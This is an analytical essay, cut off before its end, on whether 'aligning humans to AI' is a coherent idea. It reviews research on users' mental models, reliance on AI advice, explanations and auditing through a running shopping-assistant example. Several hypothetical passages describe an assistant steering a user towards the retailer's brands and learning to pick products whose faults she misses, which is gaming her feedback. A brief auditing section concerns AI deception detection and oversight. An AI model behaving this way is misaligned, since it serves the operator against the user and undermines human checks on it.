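A mental model is made up of beliefs, so, like the detective's notes, it should change when it is wrong about its object. Joan's model of the assistant is accurate if she can predict what it will do with her requests, especially when it will get them wrong. She can do this without knowing anything about neural networks, just as a driver can know that his car skids on wet leaves without knowing why. Someone else could know how developers train language models and still not know whether this one will remember that Joan's son is allergic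 to nuts.

Users need to know where an AI system makes mistakes, not just how often. If Joan knows only that the assistant gets nine items in ten right, she still has to check all ten, but if she knows that it goes wrong with anything sold by weight, she can check only the cheese.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI that is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on nearby ones, shows the value of this knowledge. It compares a user who relies on the AI for everything with an ideal user who knows how uncertain the AI is on each task and uses it only where she expects to do at least as well as without it. Suppose that, compared with doing the work herself, Joan would gain £2 by using the AI for one task, gain £1 on another, and lose £4 on a third. Using it for all three would leave her £1 worse off, but she would be £3 better off if she skipped the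 third. Because the informed user can always skip the losing tasks, she never does worse than the user who relies on the AI for everything.

Nobody has the perfect knowledge this comparison assumes, but both users want the same things, so the whole gain comes from knowing more. Joan adjusts to facts about the assistant, which may include that it steers her towards the retailer's own brands. She does not have to adopt the retailer's aim of selling them.

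### Do explanations improve people's predictions?

If success means accuracy, researchers can measure it by asking people to predict what a system will do. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, did this with an image classifier, a program that names what is in a photo, which was right about 79% of the time. They showed online crowd workers photos that it had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to choose, from five options, the wrong label it had given. Some workers also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photo that mattered most to the classifier's decision. If the maps explained the classifier well, those workers should have guessed better than the others.

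Workers guessed worse with the maps. In the first experiment, they were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Because most of them had taken part in both conditions, Shen and Huang ran a stricter version with 200 new photos and two separate groups, which were right 63% of the time with maps and 73% without. The maps did the most harm where the classifier had confused things that look alike or had relied on the background, as when it labeled a photo of a bathroom "shower curtain" although the photo showed no curtain. They may have helped slightly where the classifier had used only part of an object, but that difference was not statistically significant.

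The study is small, and it showed maps from three methods on the same page, so bad maps could have obscured a good one. Shen and Huang also drew the four other options at random from 1,000 labels, so workers could often succeed by choosing the option that most resembled the photo. This may be why they did so well without help.

The 2024 review, also led by Hua Shen, uses this study of unhelpful explanations to argue for a second direction. The review describes the study as being about error detection in "real-world scenarios", which is not quite right. The workers were doing an online task, and they had no errors to detect because the instructions told them that the classifier was wrong. The maps did not improve their ability to work out how the classifier had gone wrong, which is the more relevant result for the question of mental models.

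Language models can explain themselves in words, which might work better than highlighting pixels. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, whatever they thought the truth was. For example, the original might ask whether all birds fly and the follow-up whether some do. The volunteers did this first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

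With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but note that their small sample makes small effects hard to detect. The two-point gain in accuracy could well be chance, and some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question twice. Still, the volunteers became much more confident in their predictions of GPT-4 but hardly more accurate.

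The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model went on to apply. For instance, GPT-4 explained that free school lunches go to eligible pupils, and a volunteer could use that to predict its answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations included a plausible detail that did not settle the follow-up question, and people who had been right changed their minds. Judging a scheme for "aligning humans to AI" by how confident people felt afterwards would have counted those cases as successes.

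### When understanding reveals disagreement

Predicting a system's mistakes is only part of understanding it. Many tasks that people give to AI have no single right answer, and for these they need to know how closely the system's choices would match their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money, and playing strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close.

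In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to expect the AI to choose much as they did, so cautious people expected a cautious AI. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted any better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and they accept that newer ones may behave more as people expect. They think the tendency to see oneself in the AI will last longer, and there is good reason to agree, because people with different tastes cannot all be right if each expects the same AI to share their own.

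The phrase "aligning humans to AI" can cover both predicting an AI's choices and sharing them, which this experiment separates. Suppose Joan took part, chose the safe option, and predicted that GPT-4o would choose it too. If she then learned that it had gambled, she should correct her prediction, but she would have no reason to change her own choice. She would understand GPT-4o better because she had learned that they disagree.

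He and colleagues also show why such mistakes matter. In their model of delegation, a user's loss grows with the square of the distance between the AI's choice and the one that would suit her best. That distance comes from the AI's bias relative to people in general and the user's own difference from the average person. Someone who sees only half of each will therefore estimate the loss at a quarter of its true size.

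Suppose Joan would lose 8 units by handing a decision to the AI and 1.8 by making it herself. She thinks she would lose only 2 by handing it over, so she makes the decision herself, which is the right choice even though her estimate is wrong. The developer then improves the AI, and the real loss from handing the decision over falls to 6. Joan thinks it has fallen to 1.5, so she hands the decision over and loses 6 instead of 1.8. These numbers are illustrative, but He and colleagues derive the general result that a better-aligned AI can leave such users worse off. This is a stronger argument for the second direction than most of those in the reviews, because it shows that improving the AI may not be enough if people misunderstand it.

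When a model performs differently than people expect, people are not necessarily the ones who should adjust. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, focus on changing the model instead. They collected 18,972 examples of people seeing how a language model had answered one question and judging whether it would answer another correctly. They propose that the best model is the one whose successes and failures people can most reliably infer from a few interactions.

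By that standard, a model can get worse by learning more. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits asks it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The second model looks good at mathematics generally, so he trusts it with all three and gets wrong answers to every single-variable question. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in their data. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because short interactions made people overconfident in the models.

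Vafa and colleagues call this an alignment problem, and it is one in the AI-to-human direction, where the model is supposed to fit people's expectations. But a mismatch between the two doesn't show whether the model or its users should change. Changing one model may be easier than teaching millions of users its quirks, but insisting that AI fail only where people expect it to could mean giving up useful abilities.

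People may not need an AI system's errors to resemble human errors in order to rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw a diagram-drawing tool fail on one, three or five of ten tasks, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, each worth $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents) made no significant difference to the bids.

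To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish a tool's *alignment* with what users expected beforehand from its *clarity*, or how certain users are about what it can do. Experience can provide clarity even when the tool at first defied users' expectations. Their experiment didn't vary clarity separately, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Their calculator example is persuasive, though. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on it without hesitation.

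### Does "alignment" fit?

The 2024 review includes understanding mainly because people need it "to better specify their demands and collaborate with AI". This is a good reason to teach people about AI, but whether it justifies calling the result alignment depends on what people do with their understanding.

Understanding someone does not in itself align you with him. Suppose a man gets a call from somebody claiming to work for his bank's security team, believes the caller, and moves his savings to a "safe account". A month later, he has learned how the fraud works. He knows why the caller kept him on the line, and he can predict what the next one will say. He now has an excellent mental model of the fraudster but shares none of his aims, and he is no more aligned with him than when he was doing everything he was told.

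A defender of the term could reply that the case is unfair, because Joan wants to eat properly and a well-designed assistant is designed to help her do so. Understanding does help two parties work together when they share a goal, but the shared goal is what makes them aligned. Without it, the same understanding would help Joan avoid the assistant, complain about it or trick it into giving her a discount.

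A retailer's AI might predict Joan's purchases perfectly and use its predictions to find the highest price she will pay. No one in AI alignment would call it aligned with her just because it models her accurately. It would have to act on what she wants or values. By the same standard, having an accurate model of an AI should not count as being aligned with it, unless the framework uses "alignment" differently for the two directions.

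The word "alignment" does fit in a looser sense. Vafa and colleagues, and Anthis and colleagues, use it for a match between expectations and performance, and it makes sense to speak of bringing Joan's expectations into line with what the assistant does. "Aligning Joan to the assistant" doesn't mention her expectations, and so suggests that the rest of her should adjust too.

### Expecting less

The hardest cases are when people learn to expect less. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlights meeting requests and deliberately made it right only half the time. In pretests, people had expected about 75% accuracy. They tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge showing the 50% accuracy, a short explanation with examples, and a slider for setting how readily the assistant highlights possible requests.

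In a first study of 150 people, those who saw the gauge expected an accuracy about 11 points lower than those who did not, which was closer to the truth. In a second study, 400 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. One version raised many false alarms but missed few requests, and the other did the reverse. Both were right half the time. People accepted the version with many false alarms more readily, probably because ignoring a stray highlight is easier than finding and scheduling a meeting by hand. The preparation significantly changed acceptance only for the version that missed many requests, raising the average from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. It did not significantly change how accurately or quickly people handled their emails.

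So people came to accept the assistant more without working any better with it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of expectation changed, since "expect" can mean either predicting something or holding someone to a standard. Joan expects the bus to be late, which is a prediction, and she expects her son to be home by ten, which is a standard. When she learns that her son usually gets in at eleven, she should change her prediction of when he will be home, but that is no reason to stop minding that he is late.

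The gauge improved people's predictions. The acceptance scores are harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues draw on a theory that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got. If that is right, a company can please its customers by improving the product or by lowering their expectations, and the score will not show which it did. The questions covered whether people would use the assistant, whether they would recommend it, and whether it was helpful, productive or annoying, but not how accurate such an assistant ought to be.

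Some of the evidence supports a benign interpretation, in which preparation seems to have softened people's disappointment rather than taught them to love a bad tool. Even with preparation, people's acceptance of the version that missed requests fell after they used it, from 5.52 to 5.23. Without preparation, it fell much more, from 5.38 to 4.56.

The slider is more troubling. Of the three techniques, it had the clearest effect on acceptance. But the researchers say each person's assistant ran the version they had assigned to that person, so the slider seems not to have changed what the assistant did. If so, the most effective technique gave people a feeling of control but no information. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast their methods with marketing studies that set expectations by deception. That contrast is fair for the gauge, but it would not be fair for a slider that had no effect on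 the assistant.

Expectations can also fall without anyone learning anything. According to *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), designers can use metaphors to shape what people expect of nearly any AI system, whatever its abilities. Microsoft, for example, marketed its chatbot Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear". If the retailer called Joan's assistant "your clumsy trainee", she would probably expect less of it, and the name would work equally well whether the assistant was right 50% or 95% of the time. An accurate gauge would show a different number in each case. One way to tell information from mood-setting is to ask whether the message would change if the system got better.

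Even when the information is honest, Joan still has to decide what standard to hold the assistant to. After learning that it misses half of her requests, she might still think that a paid service should do better, switch to a competitor, or refuse to let it order her son's medicine. She might also decide that she had been asking too much of a free tool. That can be a reasonable change of mind, but it depends on what she wants as well as on the accuracy figure. If she lowers her standard only because no better assistant is available, she is closer to the people in Gabriel's discussion of adaptive preferences, who reconcile themselves to what they can get.

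### What to do when the AI is misaligned

Shen and colleagues advise people to match their confidence in a misaligned AI to its capability and track record, and this advice is ambiguous in the same way.

The natural interpretation is that people should stop trusting a system that has not earned their trust. The words "track record" support this reading because a track record is evidence, and the next sentences recommend "appropriate reliance and skepticism". Someone who follows this advice becomes better informed and harder to mislead.

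But the advice could also mean that people should get used to an AI that does not fit them. It starts from a fault in the AI but recommends changing only the humans, in a passage about re-calibrating cognition "to align with AI". A retailer could follow it by adding a notice that the assistant may favour the shop's own brands. Joan would read the notice, correct her belief and trust the assistant less, but the assistant would still favour the same products. If the retailer then called the problem solved, it would be treating her accurate belief about a misaligned system as a substitute for an aligned system.

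Shen and colleagues almost certainly intend the first interpretation, since they also want people to be able to spot risky AI behaviour and stop it. But capability and track record may be the wrong evidence, because they show how well a system does things, while misalignment concerns whose goals it serves. An assistant that skilfully sells Joan a retailer's expensive own-brand food is very capable, and its record is superb by the retailer's measure. Joan needs to know how often it chose what she would have wanted. Knowing that would protect her until somebody fixed the assistant and give her good grounds for demanding the fix.

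## Is judging an AI's outputs alignment, or a check on alignment?

Once Joan knows how her assistant works, she still has to judge each week's basket, because an assistant that often gets the cheese wrong may have got it right today. The second reading of "aligning humans to AI" concerns how people evaluate an AI system's outputs, how far they trust it, and how they audit it. "Alignment" is an awkward name for this, because a good judge of the assistant will sometimes reject its advice, and someone who agrees with it every week may have stopped checking.

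### Why agreement is a poor measure

The usual aim is appropriate reliance, or following the AI only when it is right. To measure it, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. They calculate two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance*: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often the person switched to the AI's answer.
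- *Relative self-reliance*: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often the person stuck to the original answer.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If Joan keeps an answer that the AI has confirmed, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

Suppose Joan and her assistant each judge whether 100 special offers are real bargains. Both are right about 60 and wrong about 10. Only the assistant is right about 20, and only Joan is right about the other 10. Alone, Joan would get 70 right and the assistant would get 80. The table shows what happens when she decides first and then uses the assistant's advice in different ways.

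| What Joan does with the advice | Final answers that agree with the AI | Final answers that are correct | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70 | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows it | 100 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it in 15 of the 20 cases where only it is right, and resists it in 8 of the 10 where only she is right | 87 | 83 | 75% | 80% |
| Follows it in 9 of those 20 and resists it in 2 of those 10 | 87 | 71 | 45% | 20% |
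| Judges every case correctly when they disagree | 90 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

Compared with always following the assistant, Joan loses one correct answer each time she rejects good advice and gains one each time she resists bad advice. If she rejects five good pieces of advice and resists eight bad ones, she gets 83 answers right, three more than if she had always followed the assistant, although she agrees with it only 87% of the time. With the same rate of agreement, she could also get only 71 right.

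*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, eight of which report how often people agree with the AI. It notes that this rate doesn't show whether people were right to agree. Self-reported trust doesn't show this either, since people can trust a system highly because it tends to share their opinions.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Joan's 83 passes this test, but she would fail it by always following the assistant. The test gets harder to pass as AI improves. Suppose the assistant becomes right about 96 offers while Joan alone is still right about 70, and she is right about only two of the four it gets wrong. Even if she rejects its advice on both of those, she beats it only if she rejects no more than one good tip. Accuracy then gives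 her little reason to second-guess the assistant, though she may have other reasons, such as doubts about whose interests it serves.

The ratios also require a correct answer. The question of whether an offer is a bargain has one, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may not. If Joan asks an AI whether to invite her estranged brother for Christmas, her decision can't be compared with a correct answer to show that she relied on the AI too much.

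### How often people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". They tested for it with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong, yet access to it still made people more confident. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted the bad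 advice more often.

The 13-point gap between the two rates shows that people's willingness to follow the chatbot depended little on whether it was right. But the 79.8% figure may overstate how much the chatbot misled them. If the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer, some people would have given it anyway. Asking people for their own answers first, as Schemmer and colleagues do, would have separated them from those who changed their minds.

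However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists asking people for their own answer first among the methods that can reduce over-reliance, because it makes them think before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind, so most of this evidence comes from people who had already committed to an answer. Joan never does that when the assistant presents her with a full basket, so experiments that ask first may underestimate how much people over-rely on AI in daily life.

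*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's responses while people did three tasks with a search engine at hand, and measured over-reliance by how much the false information influenced the final work. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, and over-reliance often went with pasting in whole paragraphs and skipping the step of understanding the task. Some participants hesitated over false information and then accepted it anyway, which suggests that teaching people to notice errors may not be enough, because they also have to act on their doubts.

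People who are unsure can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six questions and could decline any of them. Some could also consult an AI. AI advice made people less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The two ratios don't capture this effect because they count only whether people choose their own answer or the AI's. For the ten offers that Joan and her assistant both misjudge, her best answer would have been "I can't tell."

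### Explanations, evidence and warnings

Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. The negative results include the effect of making the task harder, which was not an attempt to improve reliance. Methods that force people to think, or that offer a second opinion, tended to help. Showing people similar examples, the features behind a prediction, or how uncertain the AI is made no clear difference. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to experts such as doctors or tax inspectors.

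Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they seem to help people accept good advice more than they help them reject bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake, with advice from an AI that was deliberately wrong on half of them. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance, which measures how well people accept good advice, was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance, which measures how well they reject bad advice, was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, which was not a significant difference. Advice without explanations lowered people's accuracy from 55.5% to 53.9%, while advice with explanations raised it from 53.9% to 56.3%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

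Two other experiments found similar results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at switching to correct advice but worse at resisting incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. An overall score alone would have suggested that the explanations helped people think critically.

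Jain and colleagues had better results when they showed people only the evidence. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, and built an AI assistant to help. They were most interested in 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about and judged correctly only 60.5% of the time. One group worked unaided, and nine other groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of the assistant's work.

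Unaided raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, judged 73.3% correctly. They did better than unaided raters when the assistant's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they had no clear gain overall.

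Evidence probably helps because people can use it to reach a different conclusion from the AI's. If the assistant shows Joan what three shops charge for the same coffee, she can spot that one packet is smaller. If it writes a paragraph on why the coffee it recommends is the best deal, she mostly learns that it is confident. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in an earlier experiment with language models, where explanations could make people rely more on the model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones.

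Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the assistant's material could be misleading and its verdicts incorrect, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. Such warnings are easy to add, but they are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so they can't help anyone tell which it is.

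The benefit of evidence did not last either. In a later round, with more practised raters from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Practice seems to have helped these raters more than any design of the assistant did, though the study doesn't show whether their skill would carry over to other tasks.

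Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a different kind of help on a wider range of problems. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people the two answers the model rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had got wrong. Across the wider set of questions, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. That leaves little room for human judgement to improve on the model, and people achieved only part of that possible improvement.

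Most of these experiments concern factual errors, but in a writing task the AI's output may be slanted without being wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers rely on an AI less when they learn about values it might have. For Joan, this would be like learning that the assistant favours the retailer's own brands, rather than that it is often wrong. Relying on it less would be an improvement only if she had been relying on it too much.

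### What auditors look for

Users judge particular outputs, whereas auditors judge the system that produces them. Being good at appropriate reliance is not enough for this work.

In the example of the 100 offers, Joan and her assistant disagree about 30. If she investigated all 30, she would find only 10 of the assistant's 20 mistakes, because she made the other 10 as well. Even a person who scored 100% on both ratios could miss every mistake they shared with the assistant. An auditor therefore needs a standard that depends on neither the AI nor the user, such as a list of the prices each shop charged that week.

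Auditors also need to check the reasoning behind correct answers. The assistant may recommend the best washing powder only because that powder earns the retailer the most, in which case it will recommend a worse one once that becomes more profitable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work showing that people can examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, which is a dangerous habit for an auditor.

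AI could help with auditing, but it may also steer the auditor. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide problems into smaller ones, answer those it was sure about and pass the rest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on any of three sets of problems about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model broke down the subject matter of the conversations instead of the question of whether an AI in them was being deceptive. How an investigation is divided up strongly influences what it finds, which is a reason not to leave that job to the system under investigation or a closely related one.

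### Correcting the AI or training its critics?

One could argue that all of this belongs to the AI-to-human direction, because criticism is how people correct AI. Developers train language models on raters' choices, so a rater who prefers fluent falsehoods helps teach the model to produce more of them. Jain and colleagues study over-reliance because they want human feedback to remain reliable enough to keep AI aligned as it becomes harder to check. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) similarly uses "evaluation alignment" for the process in which users check whether an AI's output meets their objectives.

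The framework of Shen and colleagues partly supports this position. They list human ratings, rankings and evaluations under aligning AI to humans, but they list auditing deployed AI under aligning humans to AI. Suppose someone checks a chatbot for bias before its release, and her employer then corrects it. If she repeats the check a month after release and her employer makes the same kind of correction, her work now counts as aligning humans to AI, although neither she nor the chatbot is doing anything different.

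On this view, researchers should study whether people's criticism makes AI better, and designers should make sure it reaches someone who can act on it. For example, if Joan marks an item "not what I wanted", the assistant should stop ordering it, and the retailer should find out why the assistant ordered it. But much useful criticism never changes the AI. Joan can protect herself by putting the overpriced salmon back, even if the retailer never hears about it.

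Shen and colleagues instead treat criticism as an ability people have to develop, and so as part of a separate direction of alignment. The experiments strongly support this view, since people often follow wrong advice, the popular remedies do little, and practice seems to help. Companies may not help people develop this ability. Schemmer and colleagues observe that when an adviser's goals differ from the customer's, as with a financial adviser on commission, those who design the advice often have no interest in helping customers question it. If the retailer won't teach Joan to question its assistant, schools, consumer groups or regulators may have to.

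On this view, researchers should report the two ratios separately, test people with relevant expertise, and follow them for months to see whether they get better or worse at catching errors. Designers should show evidence before verdicts and sometimes ask users for their own answers first, even though both will slow them down.

Shen and colleagues are right that people need to be able to judge an AI's outputs, but learning to do so doesn't necessarily align them to AI. As Joan gets better at judging the assistant's advice, she becomes more likely to accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The test of her decisions is the facts or, where the facts don't settle the matter, her own aims. A restaurant inspector also needs training, but nobody would say that it aligns her with restaurants. The name could do harm if a company took it literally and measured "human alignment" by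 how often staff accept the AI's suggestions. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100%, while Joan, who is more accurate, would score 87% and might be sent for more training.

The two positions also lead to different conclusions when criticism seems to work. Suppose the retailer trains its assistant on the items Joan rejects, and over a year her rejections fall from six a week to one. If criticism is only a way of correcting the AI, this looks like success. But the assistant may have learned to choose products whose faults she doesn't notice, or she may have stopped checking. With her permission, somebody could put a few bad choices into her basket each month to see whether she still catches them.

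## When people change how they work to suit AI, who is being aligned to whom?

The third thing that "aligning humans to AI" can mean is a change in people's behaviour. If Joan rejects fewer items because she has stopped checking them, her behaviour has changed, though her beliefs and values may not have. Many changes in behaviour are more benign than this one, such as learning to write requests that the assistant can follow.

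Shen and colleagues cover this reading with one broad question, about how people and society change their behaviour in response to AI. Their answers range from writing prompts to regulation, which mostly changes AI rather than people. Four kinds of change need separating:

- *Learning a skill*: Joan learns to write "six eggs" instead of "eggs".
- *Settling on a convention*: Joan and the assistant come to use "the usual Friday" for pizza, salad and whatever fruit is cheap.
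- *Reorganising a workplace*: the supermarket has Joan's sister pack baskets in the order, and at the pace, that the assistant sets.
- *Changing a law or institution*: parliament requires shopping assistants to disclose when they favour the retailer's own brands.

The earlier test was to ask what adjusts, to what, with what result and by whose standard. Changes in behaviour need more specific questions, because they take effort and the person who makes the change is often not the person who wanted it. It helps to ask whose aim the change serves, who chose it, who bears the burden, and whether anyone can undo it.

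| Change | Whose aim does it serve? | Who chose it? | Who bears the cost? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan writes "six eggs" | Joan's | Joan | Joan, a few seconds at a time | Yes, by Joan |
| "The usual Friday" | Joan's, and the retailer's if it keeps her as a customer | Nobody in particular, since it grew out of use | Joan, if she changes shops | Only by starting again elsewhere |
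| Joan's sister packs at the assistant's pace | The supermarket's | Her manager | Joan's sister | Yes, but not by her |
| Assistants must disclose bias | Shoppers' | Legislators | Mostly retailers | Yes, by repeal |

### Skills that an update can spoil

Writing clear requests is an ordinary skill, like typing, and we wouldn't say that a typist has aligned herself to the keyboard. It is also often unclear whether the user should be the one to learn. Joan could learn to write "six eggs", or the assistant could ask "How many?"

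A user's skill also depends on the system staying as it was when she learned it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a game in which online workers inspected 150 objects with an AI called Marvin, which recommended whether to call each one defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing.

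Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its recommendations earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when it was wrong, for instance on every blue square. Getting better at inspecting objects would not have helped, because the researchers had assigned the correct answers at random.

After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group of workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group got an update that made Marvin more accurate overall but wrong about some objects it used to get right. This group did worse than it would have with no update.

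Suppose a worker has learned exactly when Marvin is wrong. Out of 100 objects, she accepts its advice on the 80 it gets right and earns $3.20. After an update, Marvin makes 15 errors, and in the worst case they all fall among those 80. If she keeps accepting its advice on all 80, she earns $2.60 on the 65 it still gets right and loses $2.40 on the errors, which leaves her with 20 cents. With a compatible update, the same habits would still earn her $3.20.

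The workers recovered once they had learned the new pattern, but a mistake in the game cost only 16 cents, and Bansal and colleagues are concerned with higher-stakes settings such as hospitals. They imagine a doctor who has learned that she can trust an AI system about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time instead of 95% but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor does not know that its advice about them has become less reliable.

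Ordinary retraining can cause such reversals. When Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000, one model's score on a standard measure of performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Yet it got right only 40% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. They propose adding an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old model handled correctly:

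total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much compatibility matters relative to accuracy. In tests, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to each user, aiming for more compatibility at the same accuracy.

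This remedy reverses the direction that the reviews emphasise. The worker adapted to Marvin, and her adaptation then gave Marvin's developers a reason to adapt to her. That reason is good but not decisive. If the supermarket froze its assistant to protect its earliest customers' habits, it would keep errors that newer customers never learned to work around. It could still tell Joan what had changed before she cooked a bad dinner.

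### Conventions between a person and a system

A convention, such as driving on the left, works because both sides follow it, although a different one might have worked just as well. Shared conventions are the best candidate for alignment that goes both ways. For example, Joan learns to say "the usual Friday", and the assistant learns what she means by it.

*Co-Alignment* studied conventions of this kind in a simulated experiment. An AI had to cross an eight-by-eight grid full of obstacles while seeing only a three-by-three patch of it. A second program, standing in for a human, saw the whole map and sent short messages such as compass directions and numbers. The stand-in used a table that listed which message to send in each situation. Each time it heard from the AI, or from a third program that acted as an instructor, it had a 10% chance of revising the table.

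This design settles in advance most of the questions that make human adaptation contentious. The two programs shared a goal, and the researchers chose how willing the stand-in was to adapt. They could also limit how far it moved from its original behaviour because they had the original to compare it with, whereas nobody has a copy of Joan from before she started using the assistant.

It is also unclear whether the method's 85.5% success rate is due to the stand-in's adapting. The one-way version kept the stand-in's behaviour fixed, but it also removed the instructor and the component that matched the two programs' internal representations. In separate tests that varied parts of the method, the best version succeeded only 15.6% of the time, far below even the one-way version in the main comparison, which makes the 85.5% figure hard to interpret.

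An experiment with real people was less encouraging. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people worked in teams either with other people or with a supposed AI that a human expert secretly controlled. The teams without a supposed AI did significantly better overall and gained more from experience, though there was no significant difference on easy tasks. The sample was small, apparently 22 teams, and the expert may have behaved oddly when playing a machine. But the result suggests that people's willingness to adapt to a partner depends on what they think the partner is, which was not a factor for the program in *Co-Alignment*.

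Conventions also make it harder to leave. After two years, the assistant fills Joan's basket from three words. If a rival shop is 5% cheaper, she has to weigh that saving against the trouble of explaining herself again. She has given up nothing she values and may be quite happy, but the retailer can now treat her slightly worse without losing her. Letting her take a record of her conventions to the rival shop would remove much of this trouble.

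### A company that told its engineers to double their output

At work, the person who decides on a change is usually not the person who has to make it. Shopify, for example, has called effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

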